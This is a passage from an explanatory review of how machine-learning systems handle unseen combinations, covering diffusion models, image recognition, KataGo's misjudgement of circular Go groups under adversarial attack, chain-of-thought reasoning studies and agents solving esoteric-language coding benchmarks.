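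That correlation could have another cause, so Bradley also enforced locality directly. The modified model processes the picture in overlapping patches of five by five grid cells. For each patch, it receives only the patch's position and the marks inside it. It then keeps the central cell of each corrected patch and assembles these cells into the full picture.

This raised the limit from two objects to nine, with the same pictures and incomplete marking as before. When Bradley enlarged the patches to cover the whole picture, the failure returned, so the improvement did not come from the rest of the new procedure. When asked for nine objects, the model still drew exactly nine in only 34% of pictures, and it drew ten in 31%. Extra objects are unsurprising because unmarked patches in its training pictures sometimes contained an object.

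The models trained on pictures of single objects show the effect most clearly. The ordinary model almost always drew one object, however many marks it received. The local model drew up to five, though some objects merged. A picture with one object also has many empty patches, so it gives a local model examples of both cases it has to handle, patches with an object and patches without.

Even when a model relies on local patches, its training data may lack some of the patches it needs. As the number of objects grows, they crowd together, and a patch may contain two or three, which training on single objects never shows. Bradley suggests that this is why training on more objects raises the limit, since a model that has learned clusters of three could draw twelve objects as four clusters.

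### Instructions without a place of their own

Many instructions do not belong to one region; "watercolour", for example, affects every pixel. Bradley suggests that a model could still handle such instructions separately if each affected different internal features. As a first test, Bradley trained CLEVR models on the objects' colours without their locations. A model trained on up to five objects could handle seven colours. This result is based on a more lenient standard and a manual count of 64 pictures.

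The evidence from large models is weaker. Bradley asked SDXL, a text-to-image model from 2023, for a photograph of three different animals and specified which should stand on the left, in the centre and on the right. Each word had nearly the same influence at different places in the picture, and the model rarely put all three animals in the specified positions. The theory requires different instructions to change the network's internal features in directions at right angles (a cosine similarity of zero). The measured similarity was 0.27–0.33 between concepts of different kinds, such as an animal and a painting style, and 0.41–0.47 between concepts of the same kind, so the concepts were at most partly separated.

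Nobody outside the company knows exactly what SDXL's training data contain, so Bradley also examined a model trained on a known set of 50 million Flickr images. This model produced some plausible pictures of a cow jumping over a candlestick, a combination that was not in the captions. The captions did include a cat eating sushi, although that combination might seem new.

Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, tested ordinary diffusion models without giving them the objects' locations. Each instruction specified two objects' colours, a colour and a number of objects, or a colour and the angle between two objects. As the researchers held out more of the 100 possible combinations, accuracy on the unseen ones fell, even with 100,000 training pictures. Accuracy fell most for angles, which describe a relation between two positions.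 In a separate experiment on counting alone, confining objects to fixed areas of the picture greatly improved accuracy.

Diffusion models also struggle to extrapolate to new numbers of objects when they aren't given the objects' locations. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to draw two to seven circles from the number alone. Average accuracy on 0, 1, 8 and 9 circles was 52.5%, with large differences between runs. A different architecture raised it to 79.6%, so architecture matters as well as the missing locations.

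Another approach adds up the scores a model gives for separate instructions as it generates an image. Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026) found in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* that this often fails when the combined images are very unlikely under each instruction alone. The learned scores are inaccurate for such images because training rarely included anything like them. A method designed to correct the combination made the results worse because it relied on the same inaccurate scores. The individual scores therefore need to be accurate, whatever rule is used to combine them.

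### Recognising unseen combinations

An object's colour and shape can't be separated by dividing a picture into regions. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) studied combinations of such attributes in image-recognition models. Each experiment used two attributes, such as colour and digit, with n values each, giving n² possible combinations. The training data included k combinations for each value, and the model had to name both attributes in pictures of the remaining combinations.

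When each attribute had three values and each value appeared in two combinations in training, a standard convolutional network was nearly perfect on familiar combinations. On unseen ones, accuracy dropped by 27–95%, although in every dataset accuracy on at least one attribute dropped by only 3–17%. For coloured digits, accuracy in naming the digit fell by about 78%, to below the one in three expected from guessing. This could be because each colour appeared with only two of the three digits in training, so a network that used colour to rule out the third would rule out the correct digit in every test picture. The researchers chose the best version of each network by its test score, so the reported accuracies are, if anything, too high.

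Increasing the number of training pictures fourfold without adding combinations left the drops at 60–80%. This test was very strict, because it used only one combination per value. If every red object is a square and every square is red, no number of pictures can show which property is the colour. An experiment on photographs of real objects is more convincing, because it included two combinations per value and more pictures still did not help.

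More varied training data improved accuracy on unseen combinations. With ten digits, ten colours and 60,000 training pictures, accuracy was 66.0% when each digit and each colour occurred in four combinations, and 95.1% when each occurred in eight. Adding values to each attribute also improved accuracy, even when the number of combinations per value stayed the same.

Sethi and colleagues found the same pattern in image generation. They trained diffusion models to draw coloured shapes, each on about 15,000 pictures. When each shape appeared in two colours on average, the models drew about 40% of unseen combinations correctly. With four colours, the figure was between 59% and 100%, and with six or more it was 100%. Adding more pictures of the same combinations did not consistently improve accuracy. But variety did not help with every pair of attributes. For shape and number, accuracy remained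 poor even with three quarters of the combinations in training, mostly because the models drew objects that touched, which the automatic measurement counted as one.

### When two combinations per value are enough

Uselis and colleagues looked inside their networks to see what variety changes. With fewer than 10% of the combinations in training, the features did not reliably distinguish even the individual attributes. With 25–75%, a simple classifier trained on all combinations could read both attributes from the features, but the network's own accuracy on unseen combinations was only 60–80%. Above 75%, the features became approximately additive:

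features of a red triangle = vector for red + vector for triangle

The vectors for the two attributes were also nearly at right angles, and accuracy on unseen combinations exceeded 90% on most datasets.

If features are exactly additive, very few combinations are needed. Suppose training includes a red square, a red circle, a blue circle, a blue triangle, a green triangle and a green square. Each colour and each shape occurs twice. The features of the missing red triangle follow from three known combinations:

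red triangle = red circle − blue circle + blue triangle

The vectors for "circle" and "blue" cancel, which leaves those for "red" and "triangle". The same method gives every other missing combination. For ten colours and ten shapes, 20 of the 100 combinations are enough.

The model must also be able to recover each attribute from the sum. Uselis and colleagues therefore assume that the vectors for shape and colour are linearly independent, so that no combination of changes in shape can have the same effect as a change in colour. Vectors at right angles meet this condition, but the proof requires only independence. A linear classifier can then identify the colour whatever the shape.

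The choice of combinations matters as well as their number. Suppose red and blue occur only with squares and circles, while green and yellow occur only with triangles and stars. Each color and shape still appears in two combinations, but no chain of additions and subtractions produces a red triangle. The theorem uses a training set in which a single chain connects all the values. Chang and colleagues' substitutions also depended on a chain of shared contexts.

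The theorem also assumes that the features are additive for combinations the model has never seen. Networks trained from scratch came close to additivity only after training on most of the combinations, so two combinations per value would not have been enough for them. The theorem is more relevant to models that have already learned useful features from other data.

Uselis and colleagues tested several such models, including CLIP, which learned from captioned images, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. They estimated the vectors from two combinations per value. In every dataset, the best model recognised at least one attribute in unseen combinations with more than 90% accuracy. CLIP did best on colours and DINOv2 on shapes, but no model was reliable on everything. A wider variety of combinations still helped when the researchers trained a small classifier on the models' features.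 On a set of invented shapes, raising the share of combinations in the classifier's training data from 25% to 93% increased accuracy from 64% to 84% with CLIP and from 70% to 95% with DINOv2.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, by the same researchers, derives its requirement that features be additive and at right angles from two strict conditions. A linear classifier must classify every combination correctly whichever permitted training set it learned from, and it must assign the same probabilities each time. The second condition rules out classifiers that give the right answers after every training run but with varying confidence.

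## Go: circular groups of stones

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, badly misjudged one kind of shape that beginners can learn to handle. Nobody planned this gap, whereas in most of the cases so far researchers chose a gap and built a test around it. Enthusiasts and professionals practised with KataGo for about three years before anyone is known to have exploited the weakness.

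In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of the same colour connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills an enemy group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board. A circular group loops back on itself, usually around enemy stones, and needs liberties like any other group.

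Such a loop can span much of the board, so it is a local structure only in a loose sense. Each short piece of it looks like part of an ordinary group, and only the closed loop is unusual. For a similar reason, the graph networks described earlier could not distinguish a ring of six people from two triangles. KataGo's network, however, receives the exact position of every stone, so it could learn to recognise a loop with suitable training.

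### An opponent trained to find weaknesses

KataGo's neural network takes a board position and estimates the probability of each possible next move and who will win. KataGo then searches through promising moves and replies, using the network to evaluate the resulting positions. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined to choose each move. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so its training data consist mainly of positions that arise when both players choose moves in the same way.

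In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary, a second program, solely to beat KataGo. It started from random parameters and played against fixed copies of KataGo, first weak early versions and then stronger ones with more search. It could use KataGo's network to predict replies but had no access to the network's parameters. An early adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game. After the researchers blocked this trick, a new adversary learned to capture large circular groups. Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

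| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. More search helps because KataGo can then look far enough ahead to reach the capture. A search that stops before the capture relies on the same network that misjudges the group. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

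The adversary is a poor Go player overall, and amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The researcher even won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

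Other Go programs had the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, even though it chose its moves as if it were playing KataGo. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should not win any games against programs this strong. People have since used the strategy to beat both programs, as well as FineArt and Sai.

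### What is known about the cause

David Wu, KataGo's creator, estimates that large loops whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. In professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years. If the estimate is right, an error on such loops would affect fewer than one self-play game in a thousand, so training would have done little to correct it. Against the adversary, loops decided nearly every game, which makes the density ratio about 1,000 or more.

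The 0.1% is an estimate, but the evidence that the loop itself causes the error is stronger. Wu edited many misevaluated positions to break the loop while leaving the inner stones surrounded, and the network then evaluated them correctly. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed loop and one without. The activity was similar up to layer 25, then differed strongly in a few channels of layer 26. Later training on circular positions changed the same channels in a similar way. These results show roughly where the network's processing of loops changes, but not what it computes there.

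KataGo used a convolutional network, in which most layers pass information only between neighbouring points. Wu conjectures that the network counted a group's liberties by having each stone pass a running total to the next. Along an open line of five stones with one liberty each, the total at the far end would be 5, which is correct. A ring has no end where the count would stop, so if it has four liberties, the total would reach 4 after one lap and 8 after two, and the group would look safer than it is.

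To avoid this, the network would have to track which liberties it had already counted. That is harder to learn, and the simpler method works in almost every game. Small loops, such as the ring of stones around a single empty point, cause no trouble because they are very common and a few layers can cover the whole shape. Wu was more than 70% confident that the main cause was this combination of a convolutional network and scarce data, even if the details of his explanation were wrong.

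In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu mentions another rule of thumb that fails on loops. An eye is an empty point enclosed by a group, and a group with two real eyes can't be captured. Players usually treat an eye as false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it, because the stones around it may then be cut off from each other. When the group forms a loop, those stones can stay connected through the rest of the loop, so two eyes that look false can both be real. People sometimes get this wrong too, but usually learn the exception quickly once someone explains it.

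Millions of games of self-play did not expose the weakness, although in theory idealised forms of self-play lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that playing only against an identical opponent discourages exploration. If both players misjudge loops in the same way, neither has a reason to steer the game towards one.

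### Three attempts at a repair

Tseng and colleagues tested three remedies by training a new adversary against each repaired program, because a program may learn to beat one particular opponent and still have the underlying weakness.

Wu had already introduced the first remedy. Since December 2022, some of KataGo's self-play games, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent, have started from positions with circular groups. The original adversary soon became almost harmless, winning none of 50 games against a May 2023 version that used only 32 visits. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits. Wu later added positions from newer attacks, but another circular attack still beat the version that followed.

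For the second remedy, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. In each of nine rounds, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play. With enough search, each new version of KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries most of the time. The researchers then tested the final version against the last adversary and against one trained separately from the nine rounds.

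The third remedy replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can pass information between any two points on the board in a single layer. The researchers trained this program from scratch by self-play and estimate that it reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. It won two of three games against professionals.

| Repaired program | Visits per move | Win rate of a new circular attack |
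|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, against the last adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, against the separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, against the separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows do not rank the remedies, because the adversaries and the amounts of search differ. The nine rounds gave some protection. The separate adversary needed less than 5% of the computing power spent on the program it attacked, but it almost stopped winning when that program searched more. The original adversary had kept winning against the unrepaired KataGo even when KataGo searched far more than that.

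The vision transformer result counts against part of Wu's conjecture, because this network has the same weakness even though it does not have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. Even the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. Convolution is therefore not necessary for the failure, though it may still contribute, and the transformer may have learned a similar way of counting. Scarce training data could also explain the weakness, since the transformer learned from its own games too. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause, but do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

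An experiment in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* bears on both suspected causes. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two small networks on a million games between strong human players. One used only convolution, while the other also used transformer layers. Both then played the original adversary from 24 openings that already contained a circular group. The convolutional network lost 70% of these games, and the mixed network lost 24%.

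The weakness did not require self-play either, although the convolutional network may have lost some games because it was a weaker player. Large loops are also rare in human games, so scarce data could still be a common cause. The improvement from the transformer layers is hard to interpret because Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and KataGo trained on added positions had also looked safe against the original adversary.

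### Why neighbouring shapes stayed open

The new attacks still relied on circular groups, but the one that beat the May 2024 version of KataGo used a larger and more oblong group than the original attack. Others differed in the stones inside the loop or in how crowded the board was. Tseng and colleagues report that people find these differences slight and can defend against every variant about equally well. Learning to defend against one variant did not reliably help the network defend against the next.

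Wu attributes this to the number of variants. A loop can be large or small and can have a big eye, a small eye or none. The groups inside and outside it each have some number of liberties, some of them shared, and three or four groups may be fighting at once. Even eight such features with four possible values each would allow 65,536 combinations. Ordinary fights vary just as much, but every self-play game contains examples of them, while examples of loops come almost entirely from positions that people add.

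In Bogin and colleagues' experiments with programs, by contrast, keeping half of a group of similar pairs in training was enough to restore most of the accuracy on the other half. Part of the difference is that Bogin and colleagues measured average accuracy on a fixed set of examples, whereas an adversary looks for whatever the network still gets wrong. A network could judge 99% of circular positions correctly and still lose most of its games to an opponent that can steer play into the other 1%.

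Adding circular positions also does not fix unrelated gaps. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary that used no circular group and beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits. It exploited a rule that forbids players from repeating an earlier board position. The shape it used occurs fairly often in normal games, but the rule almost never matters in them. Wu found that the network's predictions for these positions stayed the same when he changed the rule. This error spans only two or three moves, so extra search corrects it more easily than the errors on circular groups.

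The weakness may not be permanent. Defending against any one known attack took little computing power, and in the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might work, if researchers could find attacks using less computing power. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the program keep learning while it is under attack.

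### KataGo since 2024

In the interview with Go Magic, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. Wu still considers the problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to make a network reliable on all such positions, and some combination of a large loop and other features will still cause an error.

KataGo remains very strong in ordinary play. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it by two games to one (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). But Shin had a head start of two stones, worth about 17 points (羊城晚报, 2026, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*), and KataGo had only 20 seconds for each move. Shin won the second game by protecting this lead to the end, not by exploiting a blind spot. The expert who used the circular strategy had given KataGo a head start of nine stones and still won.

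KataGo has also since adopted a transformer design. AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games, reports that the new network is significantly stronger at about the same speed and makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights, but gives no results for circular groups. The earlier vision transformer was strong enough to beat professionals and still lost to a circular attack, so the new network may still be vulnerable despite its greater strength in ordinary fights.

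## Language models: step-by-step reasoning across gaps

Extra search helped KataGo avoid some of its network's errors. A language model can also do extra work before it answers, by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. These steps add no new information about the world, so it isn't obvious why they should help with a combination missing from the training data.

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, attribute the benefit of step-by-step reasoning to the locality of training data, meaning that a document usually covers a few closely connected things. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but the page on France rarely mentions the climate of the capital. A model asked about that climate can first write "the capital of France is Paris" and then describe the climate of Paris, and its training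 data covers both steps.

### A chain of three variables

Suppose storms sometimes close a bridge, and the closed bridge makes buses late. Weather reports mention storms and the bridge, and traffic reports mention the bridge and the buses, but no report mentions storms and buses together. The reports contain the following facts:

- There is a storm on 20% of days.
- The bridge closes on 80% of days with a storm and 10% of days without one.
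- Buses are late on 90% of days when the bridge is closed and 20% of days when it is open.

Let A stand for a storm, B for a closed bridge and C for late buses. The pair A–C is a gap, but one can work out how often buses are late on stormy days by going through B:

P(C given A) = P(C given B) × P(B given A) + P(C given not B) × P(not B given A)

= 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

For days without a storm, the same calculation gives 27%. A model that has to answer immediately has no examples of A with C, so it may give the overall rate of late buses, about 37%, whatever the weather.

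The calculation is valid only if storms affect the buses through the bridge alone. If storms also slow the traffic on other roads, the reports are consistent with any rate from 68% to 100% on stormy days, and further reasoning cannot narrow the range. (Path ambiguity caused a similar problem in the two-step lookups.)

Prystawski and colleagues prove that, for chains of variables and under certain assumptions, estimating the link between two non-neighbouring variables through the variables between them always gives a smaller bias than estimating it directly. Their idealised model trains only on pairs of neighbouring variables, with a penalty that pulls every estimate towards equal probabilities, or 50% for a yes-or-no variable. When two variables never appear together, no training data counteracts the penalty, so the direct estimate is exactly 50%. For neighbours, the estimate falls between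 50% and the true probability. If each learned link is a tenth of the way from its true value to 50%, going through the bridge gives about 72% for late buses after a storm, close to the true 76%.

### A hundred variables in small groups

To test the idea on a more complicated case, Prystawski and colleagues generated random networks of 100 yes-or-no variables, in which each variable's value depends on those that link to it. They trained a small transformer on a million examples from each of ten networks. Each example listed the values of one variable and others near it in the network, with some left out at random. In each network, they also chose 25 pairs of variables that were strongly related but not directly linked, and never put both variables from a pair in the same example.

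The model then had to estimate one member of a pair from the other, either directly or after writing values for other variables: those that lie between the two, ones it chose itself, or irrelevant ones. Relevant intermediate variables made the estimates much more accurate, but irrelevant ones did not. The model's own choices worked about as well as the researchers'. In 70% of cases, the variables it chose blocked every path by which one member of the pair could influence the other.

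Two comparisons show that the benefit of intermediate steps depends on the training data. When each example listed nearly all the variables, the steps made little difference. In the other comparison, the examples grouped variables according to the structure of a different network, so variables that appeared together usually had little influence on each other. With or without intermediate steps, the models then gave estimates close to each variable's overall frequency, because they had not learned accurate relationships between variables to chain together.

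Reasoning steps were also unnecessary for pairs that appeared together in the local training data, since the model's direct estimates were almost perfect. For unseen pairs, the model trained on local data became very accurate after about 120 million tokens (word fragments) of training when it chose its own steps. A model trained on full examples, which included these pairs, needed more than three times as much training to predict equally well without steps. So small groups of closely related variables can be better training data than complete records if the model then reasons in steps.

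### What a wrong step costs

Steps can also do harm, because a model builds on its own earlier answers. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, separate the benefit from the cost. In their example, a model has trained only on products of two single digits, multiplication by ten, and addition. It has never seen 7 × 26, but it can reach the answer in four familiar steps:

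1. 7 × 2 = 14
2. 10 × 14 = 140
3. 7 × 6 = 42
4. 140 + 42 = 182

The expected error is provably at most the sum of two terms. The oracle-trajectory risk is the error the model would make on the last step if all its earlier steps had been right. The trajectory-mismatch risk is the change in its final answer caused by mistakes in those earlier steps. For example, if the model writes 7 × 6 = 41, the last step becomes 140 + 41 instead of 140 + 42. If the model then adds correctly and gets 181, the whole error belongs to the mismatch term.

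Reasoning helps through the oracle-trajectory term, which depends on the model's accuracy on sums like 140 + 42 instead of products like 7 × 26. The theory treats this as an ordinary distribution-shift problem, with the final sub-questions as the test distribution. If these sub-questions resemble the training data, the bounds described earlier can guarantee a low error, even when the original questions lie entirely outside the training support.

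The mismatch term depends on how strongly each step reacts to errors in the previous ones. Suppose each step adds an error of 0.01 and multiplies the error it inherits by a fixed factor. After ten steps, the total error is about 0.02 if the factor is a half, 0.1 if it is one, and 10 if it is two. Zhang and colleagues prove that the mismatch term can likewise stay bounded, grow in proportion to the number of steps, or grow exponentially. If small errors can cause arbitrarily large changes in later questions or answers, the term has no upper limit, even for a model that answers each question almost exactly right.

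The theory assumes that the sub-questions are given and that answering them correctly leads to the correct result. A model that has to generate its own sub-questions may reach a wrong result even if it answers them all correctly.

### DataAlchemy: when the steps themselves fail

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* They built DataAlchemy, an artificial environment in which models apply operations to short strings of letters. The operation F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. F2 moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. Given APPL and the instruction "F1, F2", the model should write the intermediate string NCCY and then the answer CCYN. The researchers trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch, so they knew exactly what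 was in each model's training data.

| Test | Steps and answer both right |
|---|---|
| Sequences of operations from training | 100% |
| A new sequence of familiar operations | 0.01% |
| A sequence with one familiar and one new operation | 0% |
| A sequence of new operations only | 0% |

The last two rows involve new parts, so failure there is unsurprising. The second row tests a gap in the sense used so far. The training sequences were "F1, F2", "F2, F1" and "F2, F2", and the test sequence was "F1, F1". The models wrote the correct intermediate string every time, then nearly always gave the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues report that the models copied the most similar training sequence, "F1, F2".

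This is much like the "lock window" example. Whenever F1 comes first in training, F2 follows, so a model can ignore the second instruction after F1 without penalty. Writing down the intermediate string does not help, because the error occurs within the next step. In the storm and buses example, by contrast, the training data covered each link well and lacked only the connection between the two ends.

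Pruthi and colleagues found that models trained on intermediate outputs were nearly perfect on new sequences of letter substitutions. The number of training sequences probably explains much of the difference between their results and DataAlchemy's. Their models trained on at least 24 sequences, so each function appeared after several others, while the DataAlchemy models trained on three.

In another test, models trained only on "F1, F2" had to carry out "F2, F1". They got every answer right but every intermediate string wrong. The two operations give the same result in either order, so a model that repeats the order it was trained on will always reach the correct answer. The researchers then paired F2 with an operation that reverses the string, so the order affected the result. Models trained on one order and tested on the other got every intermediate string and every answer wrong.

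A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the written steps produced it. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes similar evidence from larger models. In a 2025 study of open reasoning models, 30–60% of the written steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answers to mathematics questions.

Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on every string of two, three, five or six letters, often adding or removing letters to bring the total to four. Training on a mixture of lengths helped, as one would expect, since a training set of only four-letter strings contains no evidence that other lengths exist.

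Zhao and colleagues changed the format by inserting meaningless symbols, deleting symbols or replacing them. Accuracy fell as the number of changes rose, and insertions reduced it the most. The results for deletions and replacements are harder to interpret, because these changes can remove a letter or an instruction that the answer depends on.

The failures on new sequences took very little data to repair. The models quickly learned the missing sequence in a further round of training, where it made up only about 0.015% of the examples.

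### Do small models stand for large ones?

Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objects that one can't draw broad conclusions about reasoning from a model with about 600,000 parameters. The current version of Zhao and colleagues' paper partly answers this objection by testing larger models. Models with up to 3 billion parameters failed in the same way, and so did two pretrained language models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, after further training on DataAlchemy. Both pretrained models scored 100% on familiar sequences, but on new sequences of familiar operations Llama scored 8.5% and Qwen 0.01%.

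But these two models gave random answers before the further training, so they learned F1 and F2 only from the same narrow set of sequences. The results show that even a fairly large model can learn too narrow a rule from such training, but not how it would handle an unfamiliar sequence of operations explained to it in words.

Goedecke also objects to the task. A reasoning model often considers several approaches and switches when one fails, while a DataAlchemy task requires only a single fixed procedure. Goedecke calls this computation, not reasoning. The objection limits what can be concluded from the experiment about reasoning in general, though a model that solves harder problems still has to carry out fixed procedures. Goedecke adds that people also reason badly outside their own field, and that the paper does not compare models with them.

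Zhao and colleagues also support their conclusion with a theorem that bounds test error using total variation distance. Like the earlier bounds, it allows large errors on unfamiliar data but doesn't predict them.

### Test combinations that may have leaked

Even if the examples in a prompt leave out the combination "lock window", a large pretrained model's training data may contain it. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) call this combination leakage in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, and argue that it becomes harder to ignore as training datasets grow.

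In their alternative, the model sees all 16 possible examples of a small task, with no combinations hidden, and has to write a program that reproduces them. Each input is a string of four letters, with two possible letters in each position, and each output is a grid of 16 cells. Each letter determines four of the cells. A program can exploit this with a separate rule for each letter, or it can list the 16 inputs with their grids. Both programs give the right outputs, so an accuracy test would not distinguish them.

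The score depends on the size of the table of rules that the program relies on. For each of the eight letters, a compact table needs one entry for the letter and four for its cells, which makes 40 entries in total. Listing every example takes 16 × (4 + 16) = 320. Each wrong output adds 20 entries, the size of one listed example. The score is

100 × (320 − table size) / 280

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 100. A program with a table of 180 entries and no errors would score 50.

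| Model | Each letter sets a row | Each letter sets a 2 × 2 block | Each letter sets a column | Each letter sets four random cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95.7 | 57.1 | 27.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 92.9 | 43.0 | 30.4 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.8 | 7.6 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four tasks have equally simple rules by this measure, yet the models did far better when each letter controlled a row. Rows are also the easiest pattern to see in text, because their cells are adjacent. Familiarity with certain patterns therefore still affects the scores, even though the method avoids leaked test answers. A low score can also mean that the model listed the examples because that was easier than looking for a rule. All the models in this experiment date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

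### Programming languages that few people use

Another way to reduce leakage is to choose material that hardly anyone writes. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses five esoteric programming languages, which their inventors deliberately made awkward. Brainfuck has eight commands, and its programs move along a row of memory cells, changing them one unit at a time. Befunge-98 programs run in several directions across a grid. Whitespace consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, Unlambda builds everything from a few basic functions, and Shakespeare programs look like plays.

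The benchmark has 80 problems, such as adding numbers, checking brackets and counting primes. Top models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript, so they could already solve the problems in familiar languages. For the esoteric languages, the prompt included full documentation, so the models also had the rules. They mostly lacked practice in combining the two. But the languages' symbols are also rare in these roles, so the benchmark tests unfamiliar parts as well as unfamiliar combinations.

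The first scores, from March 2026, were very low. In June, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra tested some of the same models as agents that could edit files and run programs (*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, 2026). The table compares results for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting. The prompting column gives its best score across five methods, as reported in the revised version of the original paper.

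| Language | Public repositories on GitHub | GPT-5.4, prompting | GPT-5.4, as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% | not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% |

For comparison, GitHub has 684,596 repositories labelled as Python. With prompting alone, none of the five models Sharma and Chopra tested solved any problem above the easiest of four difficulty levels.

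There were two main kinds of error. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 usually wrote programs that followed the rules of the language, but many of these gave the wrong output when run, for example because they were one memory cell off. In the other three languages, 70–100% of attempts broke the rules and never ran. Many Whitespace programs, for instance, contained visible characters. The split is less clear in Sharma and Chopra's original results page for *EsoLang-Bench*, which covers an earlier set of tests and where 59% of the errors in Shakespeare and 93% of those in Befunge-98 occurred while the program was running.

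Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points on average. Examples helped more in *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025), which included the language Pyth. According to Sharma and Chopra, the examples raised accuracy on Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8% because Pyth is derived from Python and the models could use what they had learned about Python. Showing the model the output of its failed program and letting it try again, up to five times, worked better than examples and produced GPT-5.4's best scores on Brainfuck and Befunge-98.

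### Python as the intermediate step

The agents had much more room to experiment. They could run programs as often as they liked, keep files from one problem to the next, and submit up to three answers to each problem. Without being told to, the strongest agents often stopped writing Brainfuck and Befunge-98 directly and wrote Python programs that generated the code.

On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program by hand, and it failed. The model then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed every test. In raw Brainfuck, a programmer has to remember what each memory cell contains and where the pointer is. The Python program could name the cells and reuse code that already worked.

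When Sharma and colleagues then banned such generators, GPT-5.4 went from solving 79 of the 80 Brainfuck problems to solving 29, and Opus 4.6 went from 64 to 27. Generators written in JavaScript or Rust also worked, so the advantage did not depend on Python.

Python serves as a bridge here, like the one between the storm and the buses. The training data contain many solutions to such problems in Python but few in Brainfuck. A model can write the solution in familiar terms and translate it with small pieces of code. It can also run each piece to find mistakes before building on them, which limits the error accumulation that Zhang and colleagues describe. Even without generators, the two agents solved about a third of the Brainfuck problems, far more than GPT-5.4 did with prompting, so being able to run and revise programs also helped by itself.

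Weaker models scored poorly even with access to tools. The six agents' average scores ranged from 11.3% to 99.7%, although the agents differ by less than seven points on SWE-Bench Verified, a common test based on real Python projects. The researchers gave three of the weaker agents a written description of the successful strategy, then a small library of working Python code for building generators. The table shows how many of the 80 Brainfuck problems these agents solved.

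| Agent | No help | Written advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini evidently could use the intermediate step once it existed but had trouble building it. Haiku could do little even with the library, and more chances to run its programs did not help.

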